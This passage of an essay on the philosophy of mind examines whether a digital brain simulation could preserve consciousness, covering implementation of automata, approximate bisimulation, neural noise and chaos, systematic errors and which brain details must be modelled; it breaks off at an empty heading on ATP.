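A physical system P implements the automaton if we can divide P's internal state into components [s₁, …, sₙ] and find a mapping *f* from the states of each component to the values of the corresponding part, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. For every possible combination of values, being in a state that maps to [S₁, …, Sₙ] and receiving inputs that map to [I₁, …, Iₖ] must reliably cause P to enter a state that maps to [S₁′, …, Sₙ′] and produce the matching outputs. Each part of the automaton therefore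 has its own physical counterpart, and the counterparts would change one another's states as the rules require even in situations that never arise. Chalmers suggests that each counterpart should normally occupy its own region of space.

Requiring separate parts makes a difference even for the two-bit machine. We could describe it without parts, as a machine with four states. A dial with four positions could implement that description if each input turned it to the right position. It would go through the right sequence of states and give the right outputs. But the dial wouldn't have separate parts for x and y, so it wouldn't implement the automaton with two parts.

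Chalmers notes that every finite combinatorial-state automaton has a counterpart without parts that behaves the same way, but the version with parts is much harder to implement because several things have to interact in the right pattern. The version with parts is also easier to describe. A thousand neurons that are each either firing or silent can be described with a list of a thousand values, whereas a description without parts needs about 10³⁰¹ separate states.

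A description also has to specify what counts as one step. Chalmers notes that when a Turing machine writes a symbol and then moves its head, we could count this as one transition or two. He thinks little depends on the choice, but two systems match only if we count their steps in a compatible way. For example, the registers of Findlay and colleagues' computer match the system it simulates only if we look at them after every eighth update.

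Finally, the definition includes the word "reliably" but sets no threshold for it. Real hardware occasionally fails, so if "reliably" meant "without any possibility of failure", no physical system would implement anything.

### Digital computations and continuous brains

One machine can reproduce another's digital computation exactly because digital states don't depend on small physical differences. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* uses the example of an AND gate, a device that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. In an electronic gate, any voltage at or above a threshold counts as a 1, so two gates with slightly different voltages can compute exactly the same thing. A gate that uses magnetization instead of voltage can also compute the same thing. On the paper's account, the magnetic gate is a duplicate of the electronic one relative to a model of the computation, but not relative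 to a model of the electrodynamics.

The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously. A computer that stores it in 32 bits can distinguish at most about four billion values. Using more bits makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them. A simulation built from continuous components would also be approximate because, as Chalmers points out, noise would prevent it from following a continuous computation reliably.

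A simulation of a brain can be exact only relative to a chosen description of that brain. Suppose we describe each neuron only as firing or silent in each millisecond. If those facts determine which neurons fire next, a digital computer could match that description perfectly.

Errors can then enter because the computer doesn't follow the description or because the description doesn't fit the brain. For example, the thalamocortical model with a million neurons uses simpler equations in place of the more accurate Hodgkin-Huxley equations. A computer could solve the simpler equations almost perfectly and still simulate the neurons inaccurately.

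How close a digital model can stay to a continuous system depends on how that system behaves. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (Pola, Girard and Tabuada, 2007) studies this using a relation called bisimulation. Two systems are bisimilar if we can pair up their states so that paired states look the same and any move by either system can be matched by a move in the other that leads to another pair. In an *approximate* bisimulation, paired states only have to lie within some distance ε of each other. Each move must still lead to another such pair, so the systems never drift more than ε apart.

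Pola and colleagues prove that this is possible, for any ε above zero, if the continuous system is stable, meaning that two runs with different starting states but the same inputs converge. Each step of a digital model introduces a new rounding error, but the system's stability shrinks the old ones.

They apply this to a pendulum with friction and a controllable torque. Their model is very coarse, with only 25 states (five angles times five speeds), and it updates every two seconds. By their formula, an error of 0.25 (in radians, or radians per second) shrinks to about 0.024 between updates. Rounding the state adds at most 0.2 and rounding the torque adds about 0.024, so the total is still just under 0.25 at the next update, and the error does not build up over time.

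They also give an example in which this fails: a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size. Any digital model has to represent some pair of different starting values as the same state. The gap between those values grows exponentially until no single state of the model is close to both, so no digital model stays within any fixed ε forever. A fine enough grid could still track the system for an hour or a year. Whether a simulation drifts from its target therefore depends not on continuity alone but on whether the target shrinks or amplifies small differences, and on how long the simulation has to run.

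### A one per cent error

Digital machines can also amplify errors, or at least preserve them. Suppose that in a copy of the two-bit machine, each write to y goes wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others, so every transition is still right 99% of the time. We start the copy in the same state as an error-free machine, give both the same inputs, and compare them after 200 steps.

At each step, the machine moves the value in y to x. At the next step, it combines that value with the input and writes the result back to y. This creates two chains of values, one starting from each bit. Each chain passes through y every other step, so after 200 steps the machine has written 100 values in each.

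If x is wrong, then x XOR u is also wrong, whatever the input. So after one faulty write, everything later on the chain is wrong until another faulty write flips it back. The current bit is right if the number of faults on its chain is even. Let aₙ be the probability that it is right after n writes. It will be right after the next write if it is right now and the write succeeds, or if it is wrong now and the write fails:

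aₙ₊₁ = 0.99aₙ + 0.01(1 − aₙ) = 0.01 + 0.98aₙ

Since a₀ = 1, this gives aₙ = ½(1 + 0.98ⁿ). The probability that the bit matches the error-free machine's is about 0.91 after 10 writes, 0.68 after 50 and 0.57 after 100. A coin toss would match it with probability 0.5.

The copy's transitions are 99% accurate, so it nearly preserves the rule. But it loses the particular history, and its current state agrees with the error-free machine's little more than it would by chance.

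This happens because the machine never erases anything. If we change the rule for y to y′ = u and keep the same fault rate, a faulty value moves from y to x and then disappears. y is then right 99% of the time, however long the machine runs. To predict how far a simulation will drift, we therefore need to know both the error per step and what happens to an error after it occurs.

A functional isomorph has to match both the organisation and the state of the original. The faulty copy in the example has almost the same organisation, but after 200 steps it is probably in the wrong state. If a simulated brain drifted like this, a functionalist might expect it to have an experience that the original brain could have had on another occasion, but not the one the original is having now.

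### Matching a random system

So far the original has been a machine that never makes mistakes, but Kanai and Ma describe brains as noisy and partly random. Suppose the faulty machine is the original, and its faults are part of how it normally works. We build a second machine with the same rules and the same fault rate. The second machine is an accurate copy, but if both start in the same state and receive the same inputs, the probability that a given bit agrees after 200 steps is only ½(1 + 0.98²⁰⁰), or about 0.51, because each machine has now had 100 chances for a fault on the relevant chain.

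The error-free machine would agree with the original more often, with probability 0.57. If we judged simulations by whether they reproduced the same events, we would prefer a machine that gets the original's probabilities wrong over one that gets them exactly right.

A better standard for random systems is matching in distribution. The simulation gives every possible course of events the same probability as the original does, even though different events may actually happen in each. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, state the exact version of this for systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. The definition groups states into classes, and two states s and t can belong to the same class only if they have the same visible properties and, for every class C,

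P(s)(C) = P(t)(C),

where P(s)(C) is the probability of moving from s to some state in C. Two machines with the same rules and fault rate satisfy this condition, whatever faults each of them happens to suffer.

Random systems can also produce the same outputs while differing inside. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives an example with two starting states. From either one, the system outputs "a, a, b" half the time and "a, a, c" half the time. From one, the system in effect tosses a coin at its first move and keeps the result hidden, while from the other it tosses the coin at its second move. Nobody could tell the two apart from their outputs, however many runs they recorded. But after the first move, the last output is settled in one case and still open in the other, so the starting states are not bisimilar.

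### Measuring a near match

Exact matching in distribution is fragile. Spork and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to a single probability can stop two states from being bisimilar. For example, a machine with a fault rate of 0.010001 would not match one with a fault rate of 0.01. Computer scientists have therefore defined many approximate versions of bisimilarity, and their error terms measure different things.

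In Bian and Abate's version, ε is a difference in probability. Whatever set of states one system might move into, the other must have at least the same probability, minus ε, of moving into states paired with that set. The error-free and faulty two-bit machines are related in this way with ε = 0.01. Bian and Abate prove that, over k steps, the probabilities that two such systems give to any set of visible histories differ by at most

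1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For ε = 0.01 and 200 steps, this limit is about 0.87. If both bits are visible, the two machines reach it exactly, because the faulty machine has a 0.13 probability of completing all 200 steps without a fault.

Bian and Abate also explain what the number means in practice. Suppose a fair coin picks one of the two machines, and an observer who knows how both work has to guess which it is by watching it run. The best strategy is right 50.5% of the time after one step and 93% of the time after 200. They warn that a very similar-looking definition in the literature doesn't limit the observer in this way. Under that definition, the observer can be nearly certain of guessing correctly within two steps, however small ε is.

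Pola and colleagues' ε is a distance, not a probability, so it limits the size of every error, however rare. The faulty machine scores badly on this measure because a wrong bit is the largest error a bit can have. A simulation in which every voltage was slightly too high would score well. But if the exact voltages were visible, the same simulation would score as badly as possible on Bian and Abate's measure, because its state would never look the same as the original's.

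Timing raises a similar problem. If a simulated neuron fires a millisecond late, comparing voltages at the same instant will show a large error, although the spike is the right size and almost on time. *HpC* (2025) presents a formal language for systems that mix continuous and digital parts, and describes a version of approximate bisimulation with separate tolerances for time and value. Engineers can use this version to prove that a digital program stays close to the continuous model it came from.

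In many of these definitions, including Bian and Abate's, tolerances add up. If A matches B to within ε, and B matches C to within ε, then A is guaranteed to match C only to within 2ε, so a long series of negligible changes can produce a large one. Spork and colleagues discuss versions that require near-matching to be transitive, but these have odd results, such as distinguishing systems that are exactly bisimilar.

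None of these relations compares the systems' parts. The four-position dial is bisimilar to the two-bit machine even if we label each position with the values of x and y. Causal abstraction comes closer to what Chalmers requires, because it compares what happens when someone sets part of a system to a chosen value.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the example of the climate pattern El Niño. A detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific, and a simple model has one variable for the overall wind pattern and one for the overall temperature pattern. If we change the winds in the detailed model, there are two ways to predict the overall temperature pattern. We can run the detailed model and then summarise the result, or we can summarise the change first and then run the simple model. If the two predictions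 always agree, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. Otherwise, its error is the largest disagreement:

error = max d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(u\*, i\*))

Here M_L is the detailed model, M_H is the simple one, and τ translates detailed states into simple ones. The maximum is taken over all background conditions u and all permitted interventions i. Stars mark their translations into the simple model's terms, and d measures the distance between two results. The simple model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if this error is at most α. For a brain, the detailed model might describe molecules and the simple one neurons.

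The worst case can be a harsh test. A model that tracks only a room's average temperature would predict badly if someone brought that average to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define versions that average the error over likely conditions and interventions, or that measure the probability of an error larger than a chosen size. The choice makes a big difference for the two-bit machine. If a wrong value of y counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the worst-case error after 200 steps is 1 and the average error is 0.43. After a single step, the average error is only 0.01.

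All of these numbers also depend on the distance d, which Beckers and colleagues let the modeller choose. In their example, a researcher who isn't interested in people's heights can give height a weight of zero, so that mistakes about height don't count. A small error is therefore reassuring about consciousness only if d gives weight to whatever experience depends on. Kanai and Ma list several things a distance between two systems' organisations might include, such as transition probabilities, responses to interventions and the flow of information, but don't choose between them. They have also worked out their exact relation only for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and they say brains are not systems of this kind.

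Accuracy at a fine grain also doesn't guarantee accuracy at a coarser one. Beckers and colleagues show that if a detailed model is wrong by at most α, a simple model that summarises it perfectly may be wrong about the real system by up to kα, where k is the largest factor by which summarising can magnify a difference. The definitions don't require k to be small. For example, if a neuron's voltage is just below the firing threshold, a tiny rounding error can make the simulated neuron fire when the real one doesn't.

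## Noise, chaos and continuous quantities

If a simulated neuron fires when the real one would not have, the error can spread to other neurons it acts on. Functionalists can reply that real neurons are unreliable too. Synapses fail at random and heat jostles every molecule, so a brain probably wouldn't do exactly the same thing twice even if it could start again from the same state. If a brain can have a mind without being exactly repeatable, perhaps a simulation can have one without being an exact copy.

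In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the objection that a digital machine might be unable to mimic a nervous system, because a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. He replied that a digital machine doesn't have to give the same answer as a continuous one. If someone asks for the value of π, the digital machine can choose at random among values like 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities. A questioner would then find it hard to tell it from a slightly inaccurate continuous machine.

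### The noise argument

Chalmers develops this reply in more detail. He is answering the objection that his automata, whose parts each have a finite number of states, leave out continuous quantities that a mind may depend on. He could let each part take any real number as its state, or replace the step-by-step rules with differential equations. But he thinks a discrete simulation is good enough, for roughly this reason:

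1. A discrete simulation can follow a continuous process to any required degree of accuracy.
2. Brains are noisy, and the noise constantly disturbs their continuous quantities.
3. Noise washes out very fine differences in those quantities, so the proper working of a mind can't depend on them.
4. Therefore an accurate enough simulation will do something the brain itself might have done if the noise had been a little different.

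Chalmers says that (4) is "all that a proponent of artificial intelligence need claim". It doesn't imply that the simulation will do what the brain actually does. Matching a brain's *history*, the particular sequence of events in it, is different from matching its *capacities*, such as the ability to recognise a face or add two numbers. The noise argument is meant to show only that a simulation can match the capacities.

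The first premise is true unless the brain relies on uncomputable physics. But it is less useful if the brain is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state tend to grow exponentially. If an error doubles every 10 milliseconds, it doubles 100 times in one second and grows by a factor of about 10³⁰. To track the brain for a second, we would need to start with about 30 more decimal places than we want at the end, and each further second would require another 30. A computer could store all these digits, but nobody could measure a brain that precisely. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two premises.

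Rounding might also change what kind of behaviour a chaotic system shows. For example, one system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Most starting numbers wander forever. In binary, each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first one, so a computer that stores 32 binary digits runs out after 32 steps and stays at 0. But if the computer adds a random digit at the right-hand end at each step, the number keeps wandering, with exactly the same statistics as the original system has from a random starting point.

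Eliasmith, in *Discreteness and Relevance*, gives a similar reply to Roman Poznanski, who thought that neural systems need chaos and that chaotic systems usually fall into repetitive cycles when made discrete. Eliasmith points out that the analysis Poznanski cites assumes a system without noise, and that adding noise reduces the problem. So noise can make a digital simulation more lifelike, and it is also a reason the simulation need not be exact.

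### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from its whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced 28 more, the next stage would have 784. This growth can't continue for long in a network whose overall activity stays steady, but it is enough to make the details of the activity unpredictable. They calculated that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, and that these fluctuations carry no information.

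A simulation allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can run it twice from the same state and change only one thing. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, did this with their million-neuron model after turning off all its noise. They added a single spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex. The two runs looked alike at first, but within half a second the activity of every neuron had changed. The total electrical activity took 400 milliseconds, on average, to differ by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made no significant difference. A smaller disturbance, one extra input to a neuron's cell body, often had no effect and otherwise took longer to spread.

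Izhikevich and Edelman weren't sure how to interpret this. It could mean that individual spikes are too volatile to matter, so we should consider only the statistics of firing, or that every spike matters, since each helps determine what the brain does next. They support the second reading with experiments in which people could detect the stimulation of a single touch-sensitive nerve fibre. The two readings are compatible, because a spike can change the course of a brain's activity without affecting its capacities.

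*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) used a more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. This model includes noise. Synapses sometimes fail to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, or release it without one, and some ion channels open and close at random. A random number generator determines when these events happen. The researchers saved the complete state of the model and resumed it twice, with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they do between unrelated runs. The two runs remained slightly more similar than unrelated runs for about 400 milliseconds.

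They also made the model deterministic by fixing the random numbers. An extra spike again led to completely different activity, though more slowly than when the noise was on. A tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds also led to completely different activity.

Like two copies of the faulty two-bit machine, the two noisy runs diverged although they followed the same rules from the same state. This is a serious problem for the view that a simulation must match a brain's history. If real cortex is similar, even a perfect physical duplicate of your brain would soon fail to match it spike for spike. If so, and if the duplicate would be conscious, consciousness can't require such a match.

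### Reliable responses from unreliable neurons

The third premise holds only if the capacities survive when the history doesn't. Nolte and colleagues tested a simple capacity by giving their model spikes that other researchers had recorded in living animals, the ones that reach the cortex when something moves the whiskers. They kept the input the same on each run but changed the random numbers inside the model. With this input, some neurons fired at the same times on every run, to within about a millisecond.

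The model was still chaotic. When the researchers saved its state in the middle of the response and resumed the simulation with new random numbers, the voltages diverged about as fast as before, until they were no more alike than in any two responses to the same input. The model lost the details of its earlier state but still responded consistently to input from the whiskers.

The external input supplied only 7% of the connections onto neurons in one layer of the cortex and less in the deeper layers, which suggests that it didn't simply overpower the network. When Nolte and colleagues replaced each neuron's input from the rest of the network with recorded spontaneous activity, most neurons became much less reliable. So the connections that amplify small errors also help to produce the reliable response.

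*Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a network with a more definite task, working out which combination of causes produced its input. Adding very slight noise shifted the spikes noticeably but barely affected the accuracy of the answers. When the noise was 30 times stronger, the firing pattern looked completely different, but errors increased only modestly.

People who build brain simulations already check them by comparing statistics rather than individual spikes. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* tests a model of a cortical circuit by running it for ten seconds, discarding the first second, and calculating each neuron's average firing rate and how regularly it fires. It then compares these statistics with those of a more precise simulation.

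Responding to whiskers and separating mixed signals are much simpler than most of what people do, so these models don't show that a simulated person could reason or hold a conversation. The best evidence that one could is that people who know seven times eight is 56 get it right day after day, though the spikes in their brains are presumably never the same twice.

A simulation with the right capacities could still lead a different life from the original. It might notice a different bird, remember a different holiday and then make a different decision. On a functionalist view, its experiences would presumably differ too.

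### How noisy brains really are

Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the variation in neural activity is noise. When a neuron responds differently to what seems to be the same stimulus, the difference may come from something the experimenter didn't measure, such as the animal's attention or a slight movement.

In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from neurons in mice that were moving their whiskers to touch things. More than 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-scale windows after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if the neurons fired at random, and the variation was often as small as theoretically possible. So these neurons were much more reliable than cortical neurons often appear to be.

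Activity can also look random when it isn't. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a network whose output neurons follow deterministic rules but seem to spike randomly and independently. The correlation between any two of these neurons never exceeded 0.001. Someone who mistook this activity for noise might replace it with random spikes at the same average rate, and lose whatever depended on the exact pattern.

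Still, some of the variation is certainly noise. Nolte and colleagues cite experiments on slices of brain tissue in which a synapse between two large cortical neurons released neurotransmitter for only about half the spikes that arrived. The estimate for the same kind of neuron in a living brain is about 10%. In their model, this unreliability mattered much more than random ion channels did. Because the network is chaotic, even a little noise would make its exact history unrepeatable. The second premise therefore holds, but it doesn't justify dismissing every irregularity in the brain as unimportant.

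### How much precision survives

A mind might depend on the third decimal place of a quantity even if it can't depend on the tenth. Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, tries to find the limit on how precisely the timing of spikes can matter. If the exact time of a spike mattered, each spike could carry an infinite amount of information, because it takes infinitely many digits to write down an exact time. If timing matters to within 10 microseconds, a spike from a neuron that fires ten times a second could carry at most about 14.7 bits. Each tenfold increase in precision would add about 3.3 bits.

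Eliasmith argues that noise limits how much information neurons can transmit. He cites experiments by Rieke and colleagues in which measuring spikes more finely than about 0.4 milliseconds did not make it easier to recover the signal that caused them. Neurons seem to transmit between three and seven bits per spike. He concludes that explanations of cognition can treat the brain as discrete, with time steps of about a millisecond.

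The acceptable timing error may vary with what the brain is doing. London and colleagues think that cortex mostly encodes information in firing rates, because noise would disrupt a code based on exact timing unless neurons received large, sudden inputs, which the researchers rarely saw. Nolte and colleagues find that cortex can support both kinds of code, since timing becomes precise when the right input arrives. A simulation with timing errors of ten milliseconds might therefore be accurate enough for some processes but ruin others. To be safe, its builders would have to keep errors small enough for the most sensitive relevant process.

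In *Significance of Neural Noise*, Štukelj (2020) criticises the idea that brains compute with truly continuous signals. Eating a banana raises the potassium in your blood, which affects the voltage of your neurons. If the exact voltage mattered, eating a banana would always change the computation that controls your movements. It would also be hard to explain how a computation could go wrong, because if noise changed the voltage even slightly, your brain would have successfully performed a different computation. Yet when you reach for a cup and miss, we want to say that your brain attempted the usual computation and noise spoiled it.

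This is a good reason for functionalists to define organisation in a way that ignores small differences. Štukelj goes further, saying that if a state can vary by any amount without affecting the computation, the variable must be discrete. That doesn't follow, because negligible differences can add up to one that matters, so there may be no natural place to draw the line between one state and the next. Eliasmith makes a weaker claim in *Discreteness and Relevance* that is easier to defend. He says a discrete *description* can capture everything relevant to how the brain processes information, although the process itself is continuous, as in an electronic gate.

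Noise also undermines the idea that a continuous brain could do things no computer can. In theory, a neural network whose quantities had infinitely many digits could compute functions that no digital computer can. But it would have to use those digits, and noise removes the extra computing power.

Eliasmith admits that his argument supports functionalism only at the level of neurons. Noise in neurons is a reason to ignore very fine differences in their behaviour, but not to leave out the neurons and simulate only beliefs and desires.

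### Errors that point the same way

The noise argument depends on the simulation's errors being like a little extra noise. But a mistake in a program may shift every synapse in the same direction, unlike real noise, whose direction varies from synapse to synapse.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, considers how we could instruct a powerful AI to scan a human brain and run an adequate simulation of it. He assumes that the brain is chaotic, so the simulation can't do exactly what the brain would have done, and asks which differences are acceptable. In his example, every simulated synapse releases slightly more serotonin than it should. Each change may be smaller than the thermal noise, but together they might turn the person into a psychopath.

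Random errors in a simulation add up to much less than errors in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses and the simulation gets the effect of each one wrong by 1%. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out. Their total grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so it is typically about as large as the effect of a single synapse. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total is as large as the effect of 100 synapses.

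The model that Nolte and colleagues used has a weakness of this kind. Calcium in the fluid around the neurons affects how likely synapses are to release neurotransmitter. At a concentration of 1.25 millimolar, the model behaves much like living cortex. When the researchers raised the concentration, the network abruptly switched to synchronised, all-or-nothing bursts and became worse at distinguishing stimuli. So the network tolerated random failures at millions of synapses, but not a shift in the probability of failure across all of them.

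Chalmers can accept this without giving up the argument, if we interpret (4) carefully. It has to mean that the noise was reasonably likely to make the brain behave as the simulation does, not just that it could have, since noise could in principle do almost anything. Suppose the outputs of the 10,000 synapses vary randomly and independently. The chance that noise alone would raise their average by a tenth of one synapse's standard deviation is about one in 10²³, so the brain was very unlikely to behave like a simulation with that bias. The simulation therefore has to keep each error small and also get the averages and any correlations between errors right.

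Yudkowsky would like to test a simulation one piece at a time, checking only neurons, synapses and perhaps a pair of interacting cortical columns, partly so that the AI running the tests doesn't create and destroy millions of simulated people. But he recognises that purely local tests could miss a small bias that becomes important across the whole brain.

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano suggests instead testing the model with a judge as capable as the system that built it. The judge tries to tell the model's inputs and outputs from those of the original, and the model is good enough if the judge can't learn to do so. A capable judge should notice if a kind person has become a psychopath, even if nobody thought to check the serotonin. Christiano thinks a powerful judge would probably find it easy to detect a difference that is really important, but he expects Yudkowsky to think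 this is far too hard to rely on.

With this test, nobody has to list in advance everything that could go wrong. But a brain never returns to exactly the same state, so the judge can't watch it respond to the same situation a thousand times and compare the statistics. Slight biases could be hard to detect in a single lifetime of behaviour. The judge also sees only inputs and outputs, so the test would miss a difference in experience that didn't affect behaviour. Christiano mentions that the judge could also see simulated measurements of the brain's internal activity, though he doubts this would help much. The measurements would help more in judging consciousness, since mainstream functionalists think internal activity matters.

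Yudkowsky also points out that what counts as the brain's "function" depends on what we care about. We could say that a brain computes whether the total number of synapse activations so far is odd or even. The slightest noise would ruin that computation, but nobody minds, because nobody values it. Defining function this way works well for judging whether a simulation would be useful or would preserve what we love about a person, but less well for consciousness, because whether a system has experiences presumably doesn't depend on which of its functions we value.

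### When noise is useful

Štukelj describes a growing body of research in which noise helps biological systems to work, an effect some researchers call stochastic facilitation. Suppose a detector fires only when its input reaches 10. If the signal alternates between 7 and 9, the detector never fires, so we can't tell the two levels apart. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 2, it fires about 31% of the time when the signal is 9 and 7% of the time when it is 7. We can then tell which signal is present by counting how often the detector fires.

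Izhikevich and Edelman's model needed noise before it could sustain its own activity. At first, however many spikes they started it with, its activity died out within a second. They then let each synapse release neurotransmitter at random, about once a second, for 30 minutes of simulated time, while the activity changed the synapses' strengths. When they turned the random releases off, the network stayed active on its own. Irregular firing may also let a large network respond to an input much faster than a single neuron could, according to a view cited in *Presence of a Chaotic Region at the Sleep-Wake Transition*.

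These findings would be a problem for a functionalist who wanted to simulate a brain without its noise, but they don't conflict with the third premise. The detector needs noise of roughly the right strength, but the noise's exact value at any moment doesn't matter. A simulation can include noise with random numbers, as Nolte and colleagues' does, and Chalmers says his definition of implementation extends easily to machines with probabilistic rules.

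### From behaviour to experience

Chalmers's conclusion is about what the simulation does, so we need a further step to say what, if anything, it feels. The most natural step starts from the idea that your consciousness doesn't seem to depend on how the noise in your brain turned out. If a few synapses that worked at breakfast had failed instead, you might have had slightly different thoughts, but you would still have been conscious. If a simulation goes through the states your brain would have gone through in that case, a functionalist should expect it to be conscious too.

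However, a simulation could behave like a brain without going through the same states. To preserve consciousness, it would also have to match the brain internally, in whatever detail experience depends on. A critic could suggest that experience depends on differences so fine that noise swamps them. Your experience would then be changing at random all the time, in ways that made no systematic difference to what you thought or said about it. That seems hard to believe, but the noise argument doesn't rule it out. To do that, functionalists need the argument about replacing neurons.

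### Differences between brains

The differences between human brains provide a simpler argument that consciousness doesn't require an exact organisation. Brains vary in size, connections and the strengths of their synapses, and each one changes as its owner learns, gets tired and grows old. People with all these different brains are conscious when awake, so consciousness must be compatible with a wide range of organisations. If functionalism is true, a simulation that differs from a brain no more than brains differ from one another should be conscious too.

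The noise argument covers momentary errors, but not permanent ones. If a brain scan measures the strength of each synapse slightly wrong, those errors stay in the simulation. But the strengths of real synapses differ between people and change within one person, so a simulation with these errors may still be within the normal range.

Gerald Edelman, who later worked on the thalamocortical model, argued that the "enormous individual variation" in the structure of brains makes it very unlikely that they are Turing machines. Chalmers quotes this argument against the computational view and replies that computationalists don't have to say that the brain is literally a Turing machine, or that everyone's brain runs the same computation. Different brains can implement different computations, each of which is enough for a mind.

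Each person can make the argument from their own case. Your brain has changed a great deal since you were ten, and you remember being conscious then. This avoids the objection that we only assume other people are conscious because they are similar to us, so we can't use them to find out how much similarity is necessary.

A better objection is that brains vary only in certain ways, because they all grow from similar genes and the ones that work badly enough don't survive. A simulation's errors could be smaller than the differences between two people and still be of a kind that no healthy brain has. The serotonin example might be like this, if every synapse is wrong in the same direction and nothing else in the brain has adjusted to compensate. The kind of change matters a great deal. A general anaesthetic can make you unconscious within a minute while leaving almost all your brain's connections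 unchanged, whereas years of learning alter a vast number of them and leave you as conscious as before.

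## Which details of the brain have to be included

A simulation can get every calculation right and still leave out something that matters. When a shape looms over a fruit fly, a neuron called the giant fibre makes the fly jump by activating a motor neuron. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model of a fly's brain and nerve cord built from its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. In the model, the giant fibre fired but the motor neuron stayed silent. Only 13 chemical synapses link the two. In a real fly they also have an electrical connection, which the connectome doesn't record. Calculating the voltages more precisely would not have helped, but the motor neuron fired when the researchers added a strong enough electrical connection by hand.

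A simulation's grain determines which parts and states of the brain it describes, while its numerical accuracy is how well it calculates them. A functionalist therefore has to say both which details of the brain matter for consciousness and how precisely a simulation must calculate them.

### Fine enough to fix behaviour

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses a description detailed enough to determine a system's behavioural dispositions, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. He thinks a description of the brain's neurons would probably be enough, and a coarser one might be. If glia, the brain's other cells, play a significant role, the description should include them too.

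But Godfrey-Smith points out in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* that behaviour can also be described in more or less detail. Suppose two systems always press the same button in the same circumstances, but one presses it 20 milliseconds later and varies its timing more. They have the same dispositions if we describe only which button they press, but different ones if we include the timing. So we can't use Chalmers's criterion to decide how finely to describe the brain until we have decided how finely to describe its behaviour.

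We also have to decide in which situations the simulation must respond as the brain would. Caffeine works mostly by blocking the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy. A simulation without adenosine might hold a normal conversation, but it wouldn't respond normally to coffee, and it might not get sleepy after a long day. A functionalist could say that reactions to drugs don't matter, but it's harder to dismiss the lack of sleepiness.

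Even a description that completely determined behaviour might not determine experience. The four-position dial behaves just like the two-bit machine without having its parts, and a description of a brain could in principle satisfy Chalmers's criterion without mentioning neurons. Mainstream functionalists need to require that the description include the right parts, as Chalmers's own definition of implementation does. A detail might also affect experience without affecting behaviour. Chalmers thinks this doesn't happen, but he bases this on the argument about replacing neurons, and the criterion adds no support.

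### McLean's three conditions

*Is the mind a program?* sets a more demanding standard. McLean argues that the practical claim, on which a coarse simulation on an ordinary computer would have the original's experience, requires a description of the brain that is:

1. simple enough for such a computer to simulate in real time;
2. causally closed, so that the states it describes predict later states of the same kind without any finer detail;
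3. complete about experience, so that someone who fully understood how brains relate to experience could read the experience off the description.

Closure has a simple formal statement. Let A(s) be the description of a physical state s. A program P simulates the brain at that level if, whenever the brain goes from s to s′,

P(A(s)) = A(s′).

No program can compute a brain's later description from its current one if two physical states have the same description now but different descriptions later. For example, suppose the description lists only which neurons are firing. If two brains have the same neurons firing but different chemicals around them, and different neurons fire next, the description isn't causally closed.

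A closed description of a brain can be incomplete. It might predict every spike but omit something that experience depends on, if the omitted thing never affected a spike. Simplicity matters only for whether a computer can run the simulation. Even if the only closed and complete description of a brain were too complicated for any computer on Earth, a simulation based on it might still have experience if somebody could run it.

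McLean calls a level that meets all three conditions the brain's software, and argues that there was no evolutionary pressure to produce one. Engineers separate software from hardware so that different machines can run the same program. A brain never has to run another brain's program, so its mind can depend on its hardware in many ways. The separation also uses more energy. McLean notes that neuromorphic computers, whose hardware is more closely tied to what they compute, can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors.

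Natural selection also builds new mechanisms out of whatever is already there. McLean compares it to a hurried programmer who adds a feature by changing a few lines in many existing functions instead of writing a separate module, as a careful programmer would. After enough of these changes, everything depends on everything else. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this generative entrenchment.

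These are good reasons not to expect a brain to have the tidy layers of a laptop, but we should still expect evolution to have made at least some neural functions insensitive to small chemical changes. A mouse has to recognise a cat whether the mouse is hungry or full and whether the day is hot or cold, so a brain that computed something different after every meal would be a serious handicap. This insensitivity would give the brain some approximate closure. In reply to Godfrey-Smith, Rosenberg (2018) also argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that metabolism is modular. If it is, a simulation might be able to replace some of those modules with simple summaries of what they do.

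### ATP as an example

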